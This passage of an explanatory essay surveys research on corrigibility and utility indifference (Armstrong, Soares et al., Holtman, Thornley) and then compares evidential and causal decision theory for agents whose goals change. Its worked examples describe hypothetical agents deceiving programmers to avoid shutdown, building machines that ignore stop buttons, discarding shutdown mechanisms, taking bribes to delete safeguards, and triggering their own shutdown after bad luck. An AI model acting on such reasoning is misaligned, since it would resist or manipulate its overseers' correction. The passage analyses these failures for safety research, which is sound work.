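This is what the agent would expect from keeping u. Every change therefore adds zero to its expected total, however many there are.

As under the resulting-value rule, the later goal scores what happens after the change, but the agent can't gain by choosing an easy one. If the chess program replaces its goal with the constant 1, it expects 1 − 1 + 0.6 = 0.6, the same as if it kept its goal. Rescaling v makes no difference either. If every number in v were ten times larger, the sum in the first example would be 30 − 30 + 10 = 10.

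The rule requires a definite meaning for "if the goal hadn't changed". Armstrong defines this by sending the instruction to change through a device that has a tiny probability, such as 1 in 10¹⁰⁰, of permanently blocking it. The event u→u, in which the goal stays the same, is then possible, so the agent can use it in calculations without believing anything false. The agent's utilities must also be bounded, or the expectations might not be finite.

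### What the agent stops caring about

Armstrong's Theorem 4.1 states that the agent acts purely for u before the change and purely for v after it, and gains nothing by blocking or encouraging the change. He proves it using three lemmas.

By Lemma 4.2, the agent is indifferent between v and a third function, w, as its next goal if it can choose either without reducing u. Suppose v would yield 3 and w would yield 50. The totals are 3 − 3 + 10 and 50 − 50 + 10, which both equal 10.

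Lemma 4.3 is about preparing for the new goal. If the agent could do something now that would raise its later score under v from 3 to 8, without affecting u, the amount subtracted would also rise to 8. The total would stay at 10, so the agent has no reason to prepare.

Once the terms involving v cancel, the agent's choices before the change depend only on E(u | u→u) (Lemma 4.4). Suppose the agent can gain 4 units of u now, or wait and gain 6 later, but it knows that its goal will have changed to v by then. E(u | u→u) is 4 if it acts now and 6 if it waits, because an agent that still had u would collect the 6. So it waits, but after its goal changes it no longer wants the 6 units and never collects them. An anticipating agent following the present-value rule would have taken the 4.

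Armstrong accepts this because an agent that planned around the change would have a reason to influence it. He also acknowledges that the agent will sacrifice anything it may value in the future for a tiny gain in what it values now.

An ignoring agent would make the same mistake, but unlike Armstrong's agent, it also wouldn't resist damage to its goals. A commenter on Armstrong's post objects that his agent wouldn't resist a saboteur who altered v either. Armstrong replies that the designers specify which processes trigger compensation, such as certain conversations with certain people, and that the agent will resist any other change. The designers therefore have to define these processes well. Armstrong says that if their criteria for changing the goal are stupid, the agent will change its goal in a stupid way.

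### The shutdown button

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Armstrong, 2015) tests compensation on a small model. The paper calls an agent *corrigible* if the agent tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to correct it, and uses shutdown as the simplest kind of correction.

The agent acts once, observes whether the programmers have pressed a shutdown button, and then acts again. It has a normal utility function, U_N, which may contain mistakes, and a shutdown function, U_S, which rewards shutting down safely. The task is to combine them into one function that meets five requirements:

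1. The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no reason to prevent the press.
3. It has no reason to cause the press.
4. It builds other agents only if they also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, it maximises U_N.

The obvious combination uses U_N if nobody presses the button and U_S if somebody does. The agent's behaviour then depends on the value, c, of a successful shutdown under U_S. Suppose, for illustration, that normal operation is worth 10 and the chance of a press is 50%. The agent can lower that chance to 10% or raise it to 90% by deceiving the programmers, which reduces U_N by 1.

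- Leaving the button alone is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5c = 5 + 0.5c.
- Making a press less likely is worth 0.9 × 9 + 0.1c = 8.1 + 0.1c, which is better if c is below 7.75.
- Making a press more likely is worth 0.1 × 9 + 0.9c = 0.9 + 0.9c, which is better if c is above 10.25.

The safe range shrinks towards exactly 10 as the agent loses less utility by deceiving. Even if the designers choose the right number, it won't stay right as the agent's circumstances change. For example, an agent that wins the lottery has more to lose from being shut down than it did before.

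Soares and colleagues therefore let the agent calculate the adjustment. If someone presses the button, it gets U_S plus a payment that depends on its first action, a:

f(a) = E(U_N | not pressed, a) − E(U_S | pressed, a)

The U_S terms cancel as in Armstrong's rule, so every first action is worth E(U_N | not pressed, a), whether or not a press follows. The agent won't give up anything to change the chance of a press, and it shuts down when one comes, because by then the compensation is fixed. This removes the deception in the example, but the combined function still fails in two ways.

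### Machines that won't stop

Suppose the agent is writing software to run heavy machinery on a building site. Making the machines obey the shutdown button costs slightly more effort. If they don't obey it, a press will be followed by disaster. With invented figures:

| | Machines obey the button | Machines ignore the button |
| --- | --- | --- |
| U_N if nobody presses | 9.99 | 10 |
| U_S if somebody presses | 0 | −1,000 |
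| Payment after a press | 9.99 | 1,010 |
| Total after a press | 9.99 | 10 |

The agent chooses the machines that ignore the button because they save it 0.01 and the compensation offsets its entire loss from the disaster. Soares and colleagues prove that this happens no matter how small the saving or how bad the disaster.

The agent also has no reason to keep its shutdown mechanism when it rewrites its code, and would drop the mechanism for even a slight saving. Soares and colleagues trace this to a conflict between two of their requirements. An agent that acts exactly like a U_N maximiser until the shutdown button is pressed can't also give up U_N for things that matter only after the press. They don't know how much U_N it *should* give up. An agent that protected its shutdown behaviour above everything else might use up valuable resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down.

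They write that Armstrong's version avoids this failure but still leads the agent to take bad gambles. Armstrong is more cautious in his 2015 paper, which lists the neglected mechanism and the disobedient sub-agents as problems that a small change to the framework may fix.

### Pressing the button after bad luck

The other failure comes from the words "not pressed" in the payment. Suppose U_N gives 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. The agent can simply watch the toss, which is worth 5. Or it can build a small mechanical arm that presses the shutdown button if the coin lands tails. With the arm in place, the button stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads, so

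E(U_N | not pressed, arm) = 10

The agent builds the arm. When the coin lands tails, it gets shut down and receives compensation of 10, as though the coin had landed heads. Soares and colleagues point out that an agent like this may take wild gambles and arrange for its own shutdown in all but the best outcomes. If it can't reach the button, it may commit itself to doing something destructive after bad luck so that people will press the button.

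Armstrong's 2010 formula doesn't reward the arm, because it compares only worlds with the same history up to the random event. If the coin landed tails, it did so in both E₁ and E₀, so the payment brings the agent to 0 and the arm is worth 5, the same as watching. Soares and colleagues suggest that replacing the conditional expectation with some form of counterfactual reasoning might solve the problem in their model, but they leave this to later work.

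Arbital's *Utility indifference* describes a design without payments that has a similar fault. It always gives U_N a weight of 0.75 and U_S a weight of 0.25, whatever the real chance of a press. The agent then can't gain by changing that chance, and it still cares about what happens after a press, so it has a reason to build machines that stop when the button is pressed. But suppose an asteroid has a 99% chance of hitting Earth, and U_N is 100 if it misses and 0 if it hits. Normally, the expected value of U_N is 1, so the U_N part is worth 0.75 × 1 = 0.75. If the agent commits to pressing the button whenever the asteroid hits, the asteroid misses in every world where nobody presses. The U_N part is then worth 0.75 × 100 = 75, so the agent acts as if the button could deflect the asteroid.

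### Which indifference, and when to pay

In *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) distinguish three aims that earlier work had conflated. Designers may want a reward to depend on an event without giving the agent a reason to manipulate the event. They may want the agent to act as if some event could never happen. Or they may want the agent to move smoothly from one reward function to another.

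In one example, a robot at a concert gives wristbands at the door to people it thinks are old enough to drink, and later serves drinks to anyone wearing one. Half the visitors are adults, and the robot can judge by sight who is an adult with 2/3 accuracy. It loses 1 point each time it asks for ID. A person checks 1% of visitors and corrects any mistake, and the robot also loses 1 point for each correction. It earns 1 point for each drink it serves to someone with a wristband.

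If the robot adds these rewards together, giving wristbands only to people who look like adults is worth 149/300 per visitor, or about 0.50. Giving them to everybody is worth 0.99, so the robot does that. The third method, the smooth transition, treats the move from door to bar as a change of reward function and compensates the robot as in the 2015 rule. The rewards for drinks cancel, leaving −1/300 for the selective policy and −1/200 for giving wristbands to everybody. The robot therefore gives wristbands only to people who look like adults, and it still serves drinks later.

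The robot will act as if an event could never happen if it gets the same constant reward whenever the event occurs, because then only the other cases affect its choices. This works only if the event is unriggable, meaning the robot can't influence whether it happens. For example, the robot can act as if a person will check every ID, because it has no control over which visitors the person checks.

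Armstrong and O'Rourke acknowledge that the payment is unstable, since an agent that deleted it wouldn't expect to gain or lose anything. They suggest subtracting only a fraction 1 − ε of the expected later reward, with ε small, so that the agent has a small stake in keeping the payment. The fraction has to be very close to 1. In the concert example, giving everyone a wristband is then worth −1/200 + 0.995ε and the selective policy is worth −1/300 + 0.5ε, so the robot goes back to giving everyone a wristband once ε exceeds about 0.34%.

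The compensation also has to remove the agent's reason to avoid the shutdown button. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) examines a version that gives an agent, on shutdown, the utility it would expect from the moment it reaches the button. Suppose the agent can expect 5 from that point, but 8 if it takes a route that avoids the button. Compensation of 5 still gives it a reason to take that route. The paper suggests giving the agent what it would expect if it avoided shutdown, which is 8 here.

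### Holtman's car factory

In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, Holtman (2019) claims to meet all five requirements. He simulates an agent that runs a car factory for 25 time steps and can predict everything that will happen. Its reward is 2 for each petrol car and 1 for each electric car. At the end of the sixth step, people will press a button that changes the reward for petrol cars to −2. In any step, the agent can use a tenth of its production to lobby for the button to be pressed earlier or later.

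Without compensation, it lobbies for delay whenever lobbying has any effect. Raising the reward for electric cars to exactly 2 after the press stops the lobbying, but the designers have to know that number before they start the agent. If people choose it when they press the button, the agent will lobby over the choice. Holtman therefore has the agent work out the payment at the moment of the press:

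payment = value of continuing under the normal function − value achievable under the shutdown function

With this payment, the agent never lobbied at any of the levels of lobbying power he reports, and people pressed the button on schedule.

He argues that Soares and colleagues found no motive to preserve the shutdown function partly because their model keeps the agent's utility function outside the world, where nothing can change it. He puts the reward function inside the world and has the agent score its successors by its present function. Suppose that continuing is worth 10 and an agent that faithfully follows the shutdown function would achieve 5. The payment is 10 − 5 = 5, so a faithful successor gets 5 + 5 = 10. A successor with a corrupted shutdown function might achieve only 2, for a total of 2 + 5 = 7, so the agent protects the shutdown function.

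This doesn't help if the *world* changes so that even a faithful successor would do badly. The amount subtracted then falls too, and the agent loses nothing. In one simulation, a physical process was going to disable electric car production after the press, and the agent wouldn't give up a single car to stop it. Holtman adds a penalty of 10,000 whenever a faithful shutdown agent would be unable to reach a minimum score. With the penalty, the agent saved the electric line. It was also no longer indifferent to whether a second, automated assembly line would obey a stop signal, and built one that would. He also tried applying only 90% of the correction. This was enough to make the agent build the stoppable line, but the agent also began lobbying a little, much as the concert robot would with a larger ε.

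Holtman proves that the agent is corrigible in a broad class of worlds, where it can always preserve its reward function without sacrificing reward, and where physical processes don't depend on which reward function it has. The second condition resembles modification independence, and bribes violate both in the same way. In one simulation, a cat offers the agent extra petrol cars if it deletes the compensation. The agent refuses four cars but accepts six, then starts lobbying. With a penalty of 10,000 for any change to the reward function, the cat has to offer about 5,000 cars, but an attacker can then extort two cars with a threat that isn't very credible.

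Some of the original faults remain. One step before the button press, the agent stops production to install an improvement to the petrol line that it will never use. This is the same loss as in Lemma 4.4, because the agent plans as though it will go on making petrol cars. The penalty also doesn't cover a sub-agent that makes only petrol *engines*, since the shutdown function counts finished cars. For such cases, Holtman relies on the expectation that advanced agents will usually want to keep control of what they build, and his claim to have met the fourth requirement depends on this. In the second version of the paper, he adds that his later work includes an agent that meets every listed requirement but is still less corrigible than people would want.

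### Leaving compensation behind

Recent proposals mostly avoid balancing two utilities against each other. Hudson's method leaves no later loss to compensate for. He claims that it meets the first three requirements and the fifth, and he offers an extension for the fourth.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* considers agents that maximise the discounted sum of a single reward, in environments where they can shut themselves down, rewire themselves or cause a catastrophe. It shows that no single reward function meets all five requirements in all these environments. In this model, the reward is 0 forever after shutdown, so it can't depend on what the agent would otherwise have received. The result is therefore a stronger argument against ordinary reward functions than against Holtman's, which he defends only for a restricted class of worlds.

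The paper's alternative is to give the agent several rewards in strict order of priority, so that the task reward only decides between actions that every safety reward rates equally. On the building site, a safety reward for stoppable machines would outweigh any saving, including the 0.01. This ordering removes the failure to pass on shutdown behaviour, but it assumes that designers can write the safety rewards correctly. They would also have to prevent the endless checking that worried Soares and colleagues, because even a tiny improvement in safety would take priority over the whole task.

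Elliott Thornley drops a different assumption, that the agent can rank every pair of outcomes. *The Veto Variable* summarises his proposal as an agent with incomplete preferences that is neutral between longer and shorter runs. If an agent is exactly indifferent between two options, a gain of 0.01 for either one makes the agent prefer it, but two options that the agent doesn't rank can stay unranked when one of them improves slightly. The proposal assumes that developers can produce an agent with such preferences and that the agent will keep them. *The Veto Variable*, published in September 2026, still describes stable indifference to correction as an unsolved design problem.

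Another approach makes the agent unsure what people want. *The Oversight Game* (2025) explains that in the "off-switch game" of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, an agent lets a person switch it off because it treats the person's decision as evidence about its own utility function. Hudson objects that the agent must already be trying to maximise that person's utility, which is a hard problem in itself. Soares and colleagues raised a related difficulty in 2015. An agent told to maximise people's internal satisfaction might be unsure whether opiates or stimulants work better, and would be willing to learn, but it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people.

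*Revisiting the shutdown problem* changes the requirements instead. It asks only that agents behave well in specified circumstances and drops the rule against causing a shutdown request, since an agent about to cause a catastrophe perhaps *should* encourage people to stop it. Without that rule, designers would no longer need an exact balance and could make shutdown worth somewhat more than continuing. But in the model of Soares and colleagues, an agent that values shutdown too highly may do harm on purpose to get people to press the button. The relaxed version is therefore safe only if the specified circumstances exclude dangers that the agent creates in order to be shut down.

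## Whether to condition on the action or treat it as an intervention

"The probability of u′ given action a" can mean either how likely u′ is if the agent learns that it takes a, or how likely u′ would be if the agent were to take a. These probabilities differ when an action is a sign of a coming change of goals but does not cause it. The agent that pressed its shutdown button whenever an asteroid hit made this kind of mistake, because it treated a sign that the asteroid had missed as a way to make it miss.

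### News and causes

*Evidential decision theory*, which the philosopher Richard Jeffrey developed, uses the ordinary conditional probability. For an agent that scores outcomes by its present function, and leaving out the history to keep the formula short,

evidential value of a = Σ_u′ P(u′ | a) × u(a, u′)

P(u′ | a) = P(u′ and a) / P(a)

Here u(a, u′) is the score u assigns to taking a and ending up with u′. The total measures how much the agent would welcome the news that it takes a.

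*Causal decision theory* counts only what the action would bring about. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* explains, Allan Gibbard and William Harper (1978) developed a suggestion by Robert Stalnaker to use the probability of a conditional statement instead:

causal value of a = Σ_u′ P(a > u′) × u(a, u′)

The expression a > u′ means "if the agent were to take a, it would have u′". David Lewis (1981) used *dependency hypotheses* instead. Each hypothesis, K, is a full account of how the things the agent cares about depend causally on what it does:

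causal value of a = Σ_K P(K) × u(K, a)

P(K) is not conditional on a, so the agent uses the same beliefs about causes to judge all its actions.

According to the encyclopedia, a person should also hold her basic desires constant when she imagines her options. Someone who prefers vanilla shouldn't suppose that if she chose chocolate, she would turn out to prefer it. For an agent that can change its goals, this advice must apply only to the desires it has when it chooses. If the agent also held its later desires constant, it would be making an ignoring forecast.

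According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, the two values are equal if the action isn't evidence about the states that help determine its outcome and if, given the action and the state, each outcome has the same probability on both readings. A direct rewrite, where the action itself installs the new function, meets both conditions if nothing else connects the action to that function. Suppose the chess program's command has a 30% chance of working, depending on whether the interface accepts it. Sending the command isn't evidence about the interface, so the probability of u′ given the command is 0.3 on both readings. If the command were certain to work, the probability would be 1 on both.

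### An action that is only a symptom

Now suppose that some copies of the chess program have a memory fault. The fault will replace u with u′ overnight, and it also makes a copy more likely to open with a certain gambit. Playing the gambit has no effect on the memory. Out of 1,000 copies:

| | Will have u′ | Will keep u | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Play the gambit | 225 | 25 | 250 |
| Play something else | 75 | 675 | 750 |

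A program given these figures, but not told whether it has the fault, assigns u′ a probability of 0.9 given the gambit, 0.1 given any other opening, and 0.3 overall. Under its present utility function, playing the gambit adds 2 and having u′ subtracts 10.

| | Evidential value | Causal value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Play the gambit | 2 − 0.9 × 10 = −7 | 2 − 0.3 × 10 = −1 |
| Play something else | −0.1 × 10 = −1 | −0.3 × 10 = −3 |

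An evidential program avoids the gambit, while a causal program plays it. The evidential value of each opening is the average score of the copies that chose it. The causal values are the average scores that would result if the designers forced all 1,000 copies to play the gambit, or forced none to, and 300 copies would have the fault in either case.

The copies that avoid the gambit do better on average, as a defender of the evidential program can point out, but this is because fewer of them are faulty. A faulty copy scores −8 with the gambit and −10 without it, and a sound copy scores 2 with it and 0 without it. Avoiding the gambit therefore lowers every copy's score by 2 and does not prevent any faults. Lewis called this sort of behaviour "an irrational policy of managing the news". The standard example, called the Smoking Lesion in Egan's *Some Counterexamples to Causal Decision Theory*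 (2005), has the same structure. Susan would enjoy smoking, and smoking is correlated with cancer only because one condition tends to cause both. Egan thinks she should smoke.

The choice of reading also matters under the resulting-value rule. Suppose the gambit now lowers the score by 2 under either utility function. Apart from that loss, the program will score 5 if it ends up with u′, which is easy to satisfy, and 0 if it keeps u. The evidential value of the gambit is 0.9 × 5 − 2 = 2.5, compared with 0.5 for another opening. The causal values are −0.5 for the gambit and 1.5 for another opening. The evidential program therefore loses 2 units by playing the gambit, which is evidence that it will end up with u′ but doesn't make that more likely. An ignoring agent doesn't use the goal-transition probability, so here its choice would be the same on either reading.

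Ellery Eells defended evidential decision theory with what philosophers call the *tickle defense*, which argues that a self-aware evidential agent will make the same choice as a causal one. Suppose the fault affects the program's choice only by giving it an urge to play the gambit, and the program can detect that urge. Once it has detected the urge, its choice of opening is no further evidence about the fault. If the urge raises the probability of u′ to 0.9, the gambit is worth −7 and any other opening is worth −9, so the evidential program plays the gambit, as the causal one does. Critics, including Lewis, reply that some agents don't know their own beliefs and desires, or don't choose on the basis of them, which could easily be true of a program with a memory fault.

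Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, describe a case that they say this defense doesn't cover. A trading program thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would lose it $150 million. An honest researcher knows whether the scandal has happened and can predict the program perfectly. She asks it for $100 million only if there is no scandal and it will pay, or there is a scandal and it won't. An evidential program pays, because paying is a sign that there is no scandal. But paying can't affect the scandal, and because it is the kind of program that pays, the researcher asks it for money whenever there is no scandal.

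### The psychopath button

Egan also objects to causal decision theory. In his example, Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He would like to live in a world without them, but he would much rather live with them than die. He is confident that only a psychopath would press the button.

In *CDT for reflective agents*, Schwarz values pressing at 10 if Paul isn't a psychopath and −90 if he is, and doing nothing at 0. Suppose Paul starts out 95% sure that he isn't one. The causal value of pressing is 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 90 = 5, so according to causal decision theory he should press. But if pressing would make him 95% sure that he *is* a psychopath, its evidential value is 0.05 × 10 − 0.95 × 90 = −85. Egan thinks pressing is clearly irrational, since Paul would confidently expect it to turn out worse than doing nothing. But Egan doesn't return to evidential decision theory, and says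 he has no other theory to offer.

In the gambit case, the program's opening is evidence about the goals it will have later, but it doesn't affect whether those goals change. The gambit is better by 2 with or without the fault. Paul's choice is evidence about the kind of person he already is, which matters only if he presses, so whether pressing is better depends on what kind of person he is.

An action that changes goals can be like the button. Suppose a self-repair is worth 2 to a sound program, but in a faulty one it installs a u′ that makes the outcome worth −10. The program thinks it has a 10% chance of being faulty, but 90% of the programs that start the repair are faulty. The causal value of starting is 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 10 = 0.8, and the evidential value is 0.1 × 2 − 0.9 × 10 = −8.8. A program that follows the simple causal formula would start the repair, even though, once it had decided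 to, it would estimate that the repair will probably replace its goal with u′.

Some causal decision theorists reply that a choice must be *self-ratifying*, meaning that it still looks best assuming the agent makes it. Pressing fails this test. So does doing nothing, because once Paul decides against pressing, he is again confident that he isn't a psychopath, and pressing looks better. The Stanford Encyclopedia says that what to do when no option is self-ratifying is an open problem. It also credits Anna Kusser and Wolfgang Spohn (1992) with showing that this instability can arise because an option changes utilities instead of probabilities. Pettigrew's novelist Cheragh, who would regret either choice, has this problem if she judges each option by the standards it would give her.

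Schwarz argues that Paul can't rationally keep his initial confidence while deciding to press. His beliefs about himself should change as he deliberates, until neither option looks better. With these numbers, he ends up 90% inclined to do nothing and 10% inclined to press. He is then 10% confident that he is a psychopath, so pressing is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 90 = 0, the same as doing nothing. This doesn't tell Paul which to choose. Schwarz suggests that some process below the level of reasons might then decide, but other philosophers think deliberation should settle on an option.

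In *Smokers and psychos* (2010), Ahmed argues that Egan's cases add nothing to the existing case against causal decision theory. In a later book, he argues that the theory does require Paul to press. He adds a second button that does the same thing for a small fee but isn't evidence of psychopathy. Pressing the paid button is better than doing nothing, and pressing the free button is better than pressing the paid one, so pressing the free button should be better than doing nothing. Schwarz replies that the value of pressing the free button depends on the alternatives. If Paul has to press one of the two, he will press the free one, conclude that he is a psychopath and expect −90. If he may also do nothing, pressing the free button is worth 0 at the balance point.

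Dmitri Gallow and David Barnett have proposed comparing how badly each option fails the self-ratification test. For each option, the agent assumes that it chooses that option, then subtracts the alternative's value from the option's value. If choosing would settle what Paul believes about himself, pressing scores −90 − 0 = −90 and doing nothing scores 0 − 10 = −10, so he should do nothing. In the gambit case, the gambit scores −7 − (−9) = 2 and another opening scores −1 − 1 = −2, so the program should play the gambit. The proposal therefore gives the same verdict as Egan about Paul and the same verdict as the causal theory about the gambit. Jack Spencer objects that the proposal sometimes forbids an option that the agent will take, even though that option has the best prospects given the evidence that taking it provides.

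Egan also considers infallible predictions. He thinks that if an oracle says a rabid dog will bite you, you should get vaccinated and wear thick clothes rather than poison the neighbours' dogs. By the same reasoning, an agent that is certain it will have u′ tomorrow should secure what it values today rather than spend resources guarding its code. Egan argues that a causal agent may still try to prevent the outcome, because it ignores its knowledge that the attempt will fail. *Decision and foreknowledge* argues instead that decisions like these pose no new problem for causal decision theory.

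### Which reading the condition on correctness needs

Armstrong requires that no action change the expected correctness of a utility function. This condition is meant to prevent steering, so it must treat the action as an intervention.

Suppose half of all designers want cake and half want death. Designers who want cake tend to write programs that check the oven before starting work, so 80% of the programs that check have designers who want cake, compared with 20% of those that don't. A program that doesn't know what its designer wants therefore gives "cake is correct" a probability of 0.8 given that it checks the oven and 0.2 given that it doesn't. Checking the oven breaks the condition on the evidential reading, even though it doesn't affect what anyone wants. On the causal reading, the probability is 0.5 either way, so the condition holds.

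The evidential program may give something up for this news. Suppose someone else is about to bake three cakes, worth 3 in total if cake is correct and 0 if it isn't. The cakes' evidential value is 2.4 if the program checks the oven and 0.6 if it doesn't, so the program would give up to 1.8 to check. Their causal value is 1.5 in both cases.

The evidential reading can also miss real steering. Suppose a leading question raises the chance that a programmer says "cake" by 20 percentage points, but the programmers whose programs ask it would otherwise have said "cake" only 30% of the time. Other programs ask a neutral question, and their programmers say "cake" 50% of the time. The probability of "cake" is then 50% given either question, so the condition appears to hold even though the leading question influences the answer.

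The causal condition still lets a program learn from its own behaviour. If it checks the oven out of habit, it can conclude that its designer probably wants cake. It shouldn't conclude this if it checked only to reach that conclusion, because the action then didn't come from the habit its designer gave it. The 2020 definitions of riggable and uninfluenceable learning in effect use the causal reading, since the agent's choice of policy doesn't change its prior probabilities for environments.

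### Actions the agent is certain not to take

The evidential formula is also undefined for any action a that an agent is certain it won't take, because P(a) = 0 and P(u′ | a) is then 0 divided by 0. Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi argue that people shouldn't assign probabilities to actions they are still deciding about, which would leave the formula undefined even for an agent that hasn't made up its mind. James Joyce replies that people may assign such probabilities, but that causal decision theory doesn't need them.

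Filling in the missing conditional probability by hand makes the choice arbitrary. Suppose the chess program is certain that it won't play the gambit, so its probability of u′ is 0.1, and someone sets P(u′ | gambit) to x. The gambit is then worth 2 − 10x and any other opening is worth −1, so the program should play the gambit if x is below 0.3. No value of x conflicts with the program's other beliefs. If x is 0.9, the program will avoid the gambit and never find out whether that value was wrong.

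Agents that reason by proof can fall into a similar trap. In the "5-and-10 problem", an agent can take $5 or $10. Let S be the statement "if I take $5 I get $5, and if I take $10 I get $0". If the agent finds a proof of S, it takes the $5. That makes S true, because in logic an "if" statement counts as true when its first half is false. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" can also prove S. The agent may therefore find the proof and take the $5. In the discussion under *Decision Theory*, by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant (2018), Demski explains that such an agent can't discover its mistake because its predictions about taking the $10 are absurd.

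One remedy is to make the agent slightly uncertain about what it will do. Soares and Fallenstein object that the reason for the uncertainty may distort the result. If the agent would take the best action only after cosmic rays had damaged it, then taking that action is evidence of damage, and the agent would pay a significant sum to be reset. An agent worried about its goals could see any action it normally avoids as a sign that its goals have already been corrupted.

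Another option is to have the agent occasionally take each action at random. If a coin toss makes the chess program play the gambit, the gambit is no longer a symptom of the fault, and the probability of u′ is 0.3, as on the causal reading. Garrabrant comments that a true source of randomness in effect lets an agent follow causal decision theory. But the agent will sometimes take an irreversible action, such as shutting itself off. Installing u′ could be just as hard to reverse, since the agent with u′ may not want u back. The agent could learn from simulated worlds in which the random outcomes were different, but Garrabrant points out that this assumes the environment doesn't learn from those worlds too.

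Proof-based agents can use the "chicken rule": if an agent proves it will take one option, it takes another. A consistent agent then can't prove what it will do, so it avoids the trap. The rule can fail if the agent searches for proofs unsystematically. It might prove "I take $5 and 1 + 1 = 2" but never separately prove "I take $5", which is what would trigger the rule. Applying the rule to goals would also be risky, because an agent that proved it would keep its utility function u would have to give u up.

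The causal approach avoids dividing by P(a). In a diagram of what affects what, the agent erases the arrows leading into its action, sets the action to a and works out the effects. Soares and Fallenstein point out that a real agent's action comes from many transistors, perhaps spread over several machines, and not from a single point in such a diagram. If one action takes so much computation that the processor overheats and damages the stored utility function, a diagram that leaves out the transistors may also leave out the change of goals.

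A causal agent may also want to stop being one, even if its utility function never changes. Suppose someone is about to copy it and have it play a game against the copy. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Before the copying, the agent would rewrite itself to cooperate, because the copy will inherit the change. If it hasn't done so by the time it is copied, it treats the copy's choice as independent of its own, so it defects and sees no reason to rewrite itself. The agent also won't rewrite itself to resist a blackmailer who already has its original source code, because it doesn't think the rewrite can affect the blackmailer's prediction.

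Soares and Fallenstein favour asking what would follow if the agent's decision *algorithm* produced a different output everywhere that it runs or someone predicts it. One version, proof-based updateless decision theory, searches for a proof that some policy leads to the best outcome, then the next best, and so on. If the agent provably won't choose a policy, the statement that it chooses that policy implies every outcome, including the best. Soares and Fallenstein explain that such implications can't mislead the algorithm when it evaluates itself, because if it proved that it wouldn't choose a policy, it could choose that policy and contradict the proof. But they can mislead the algorithm when it evaluates a simpler program, and the algorithm also has difficulty with chance events.

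In *functional decision theory*, from Levinstein and Soares's *Cheating Death in Damascus*, the agent likewise chooses the output of its decision function. In the gambit case, the memory fault doesn't depend on that function, so a functional agent would play the gambit, as a causal one does. But suppose there is no fault, and last night the designers installed u′ in the programs they predicted would play the gambit. With the same probabilities, a causal agent would still play it, because the designers have already acted. A functional agent would treat their prediction as depending on its decision function, arrive at −7 for the gambit and −1 for another opening, and choose the latter. To do this in general, the agent needs to know what would be true if a fixed algorithm gave an output it doesn't actually give. Levinstein and Soares acknowledge that fully specifying their theory still requires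 an account of this.
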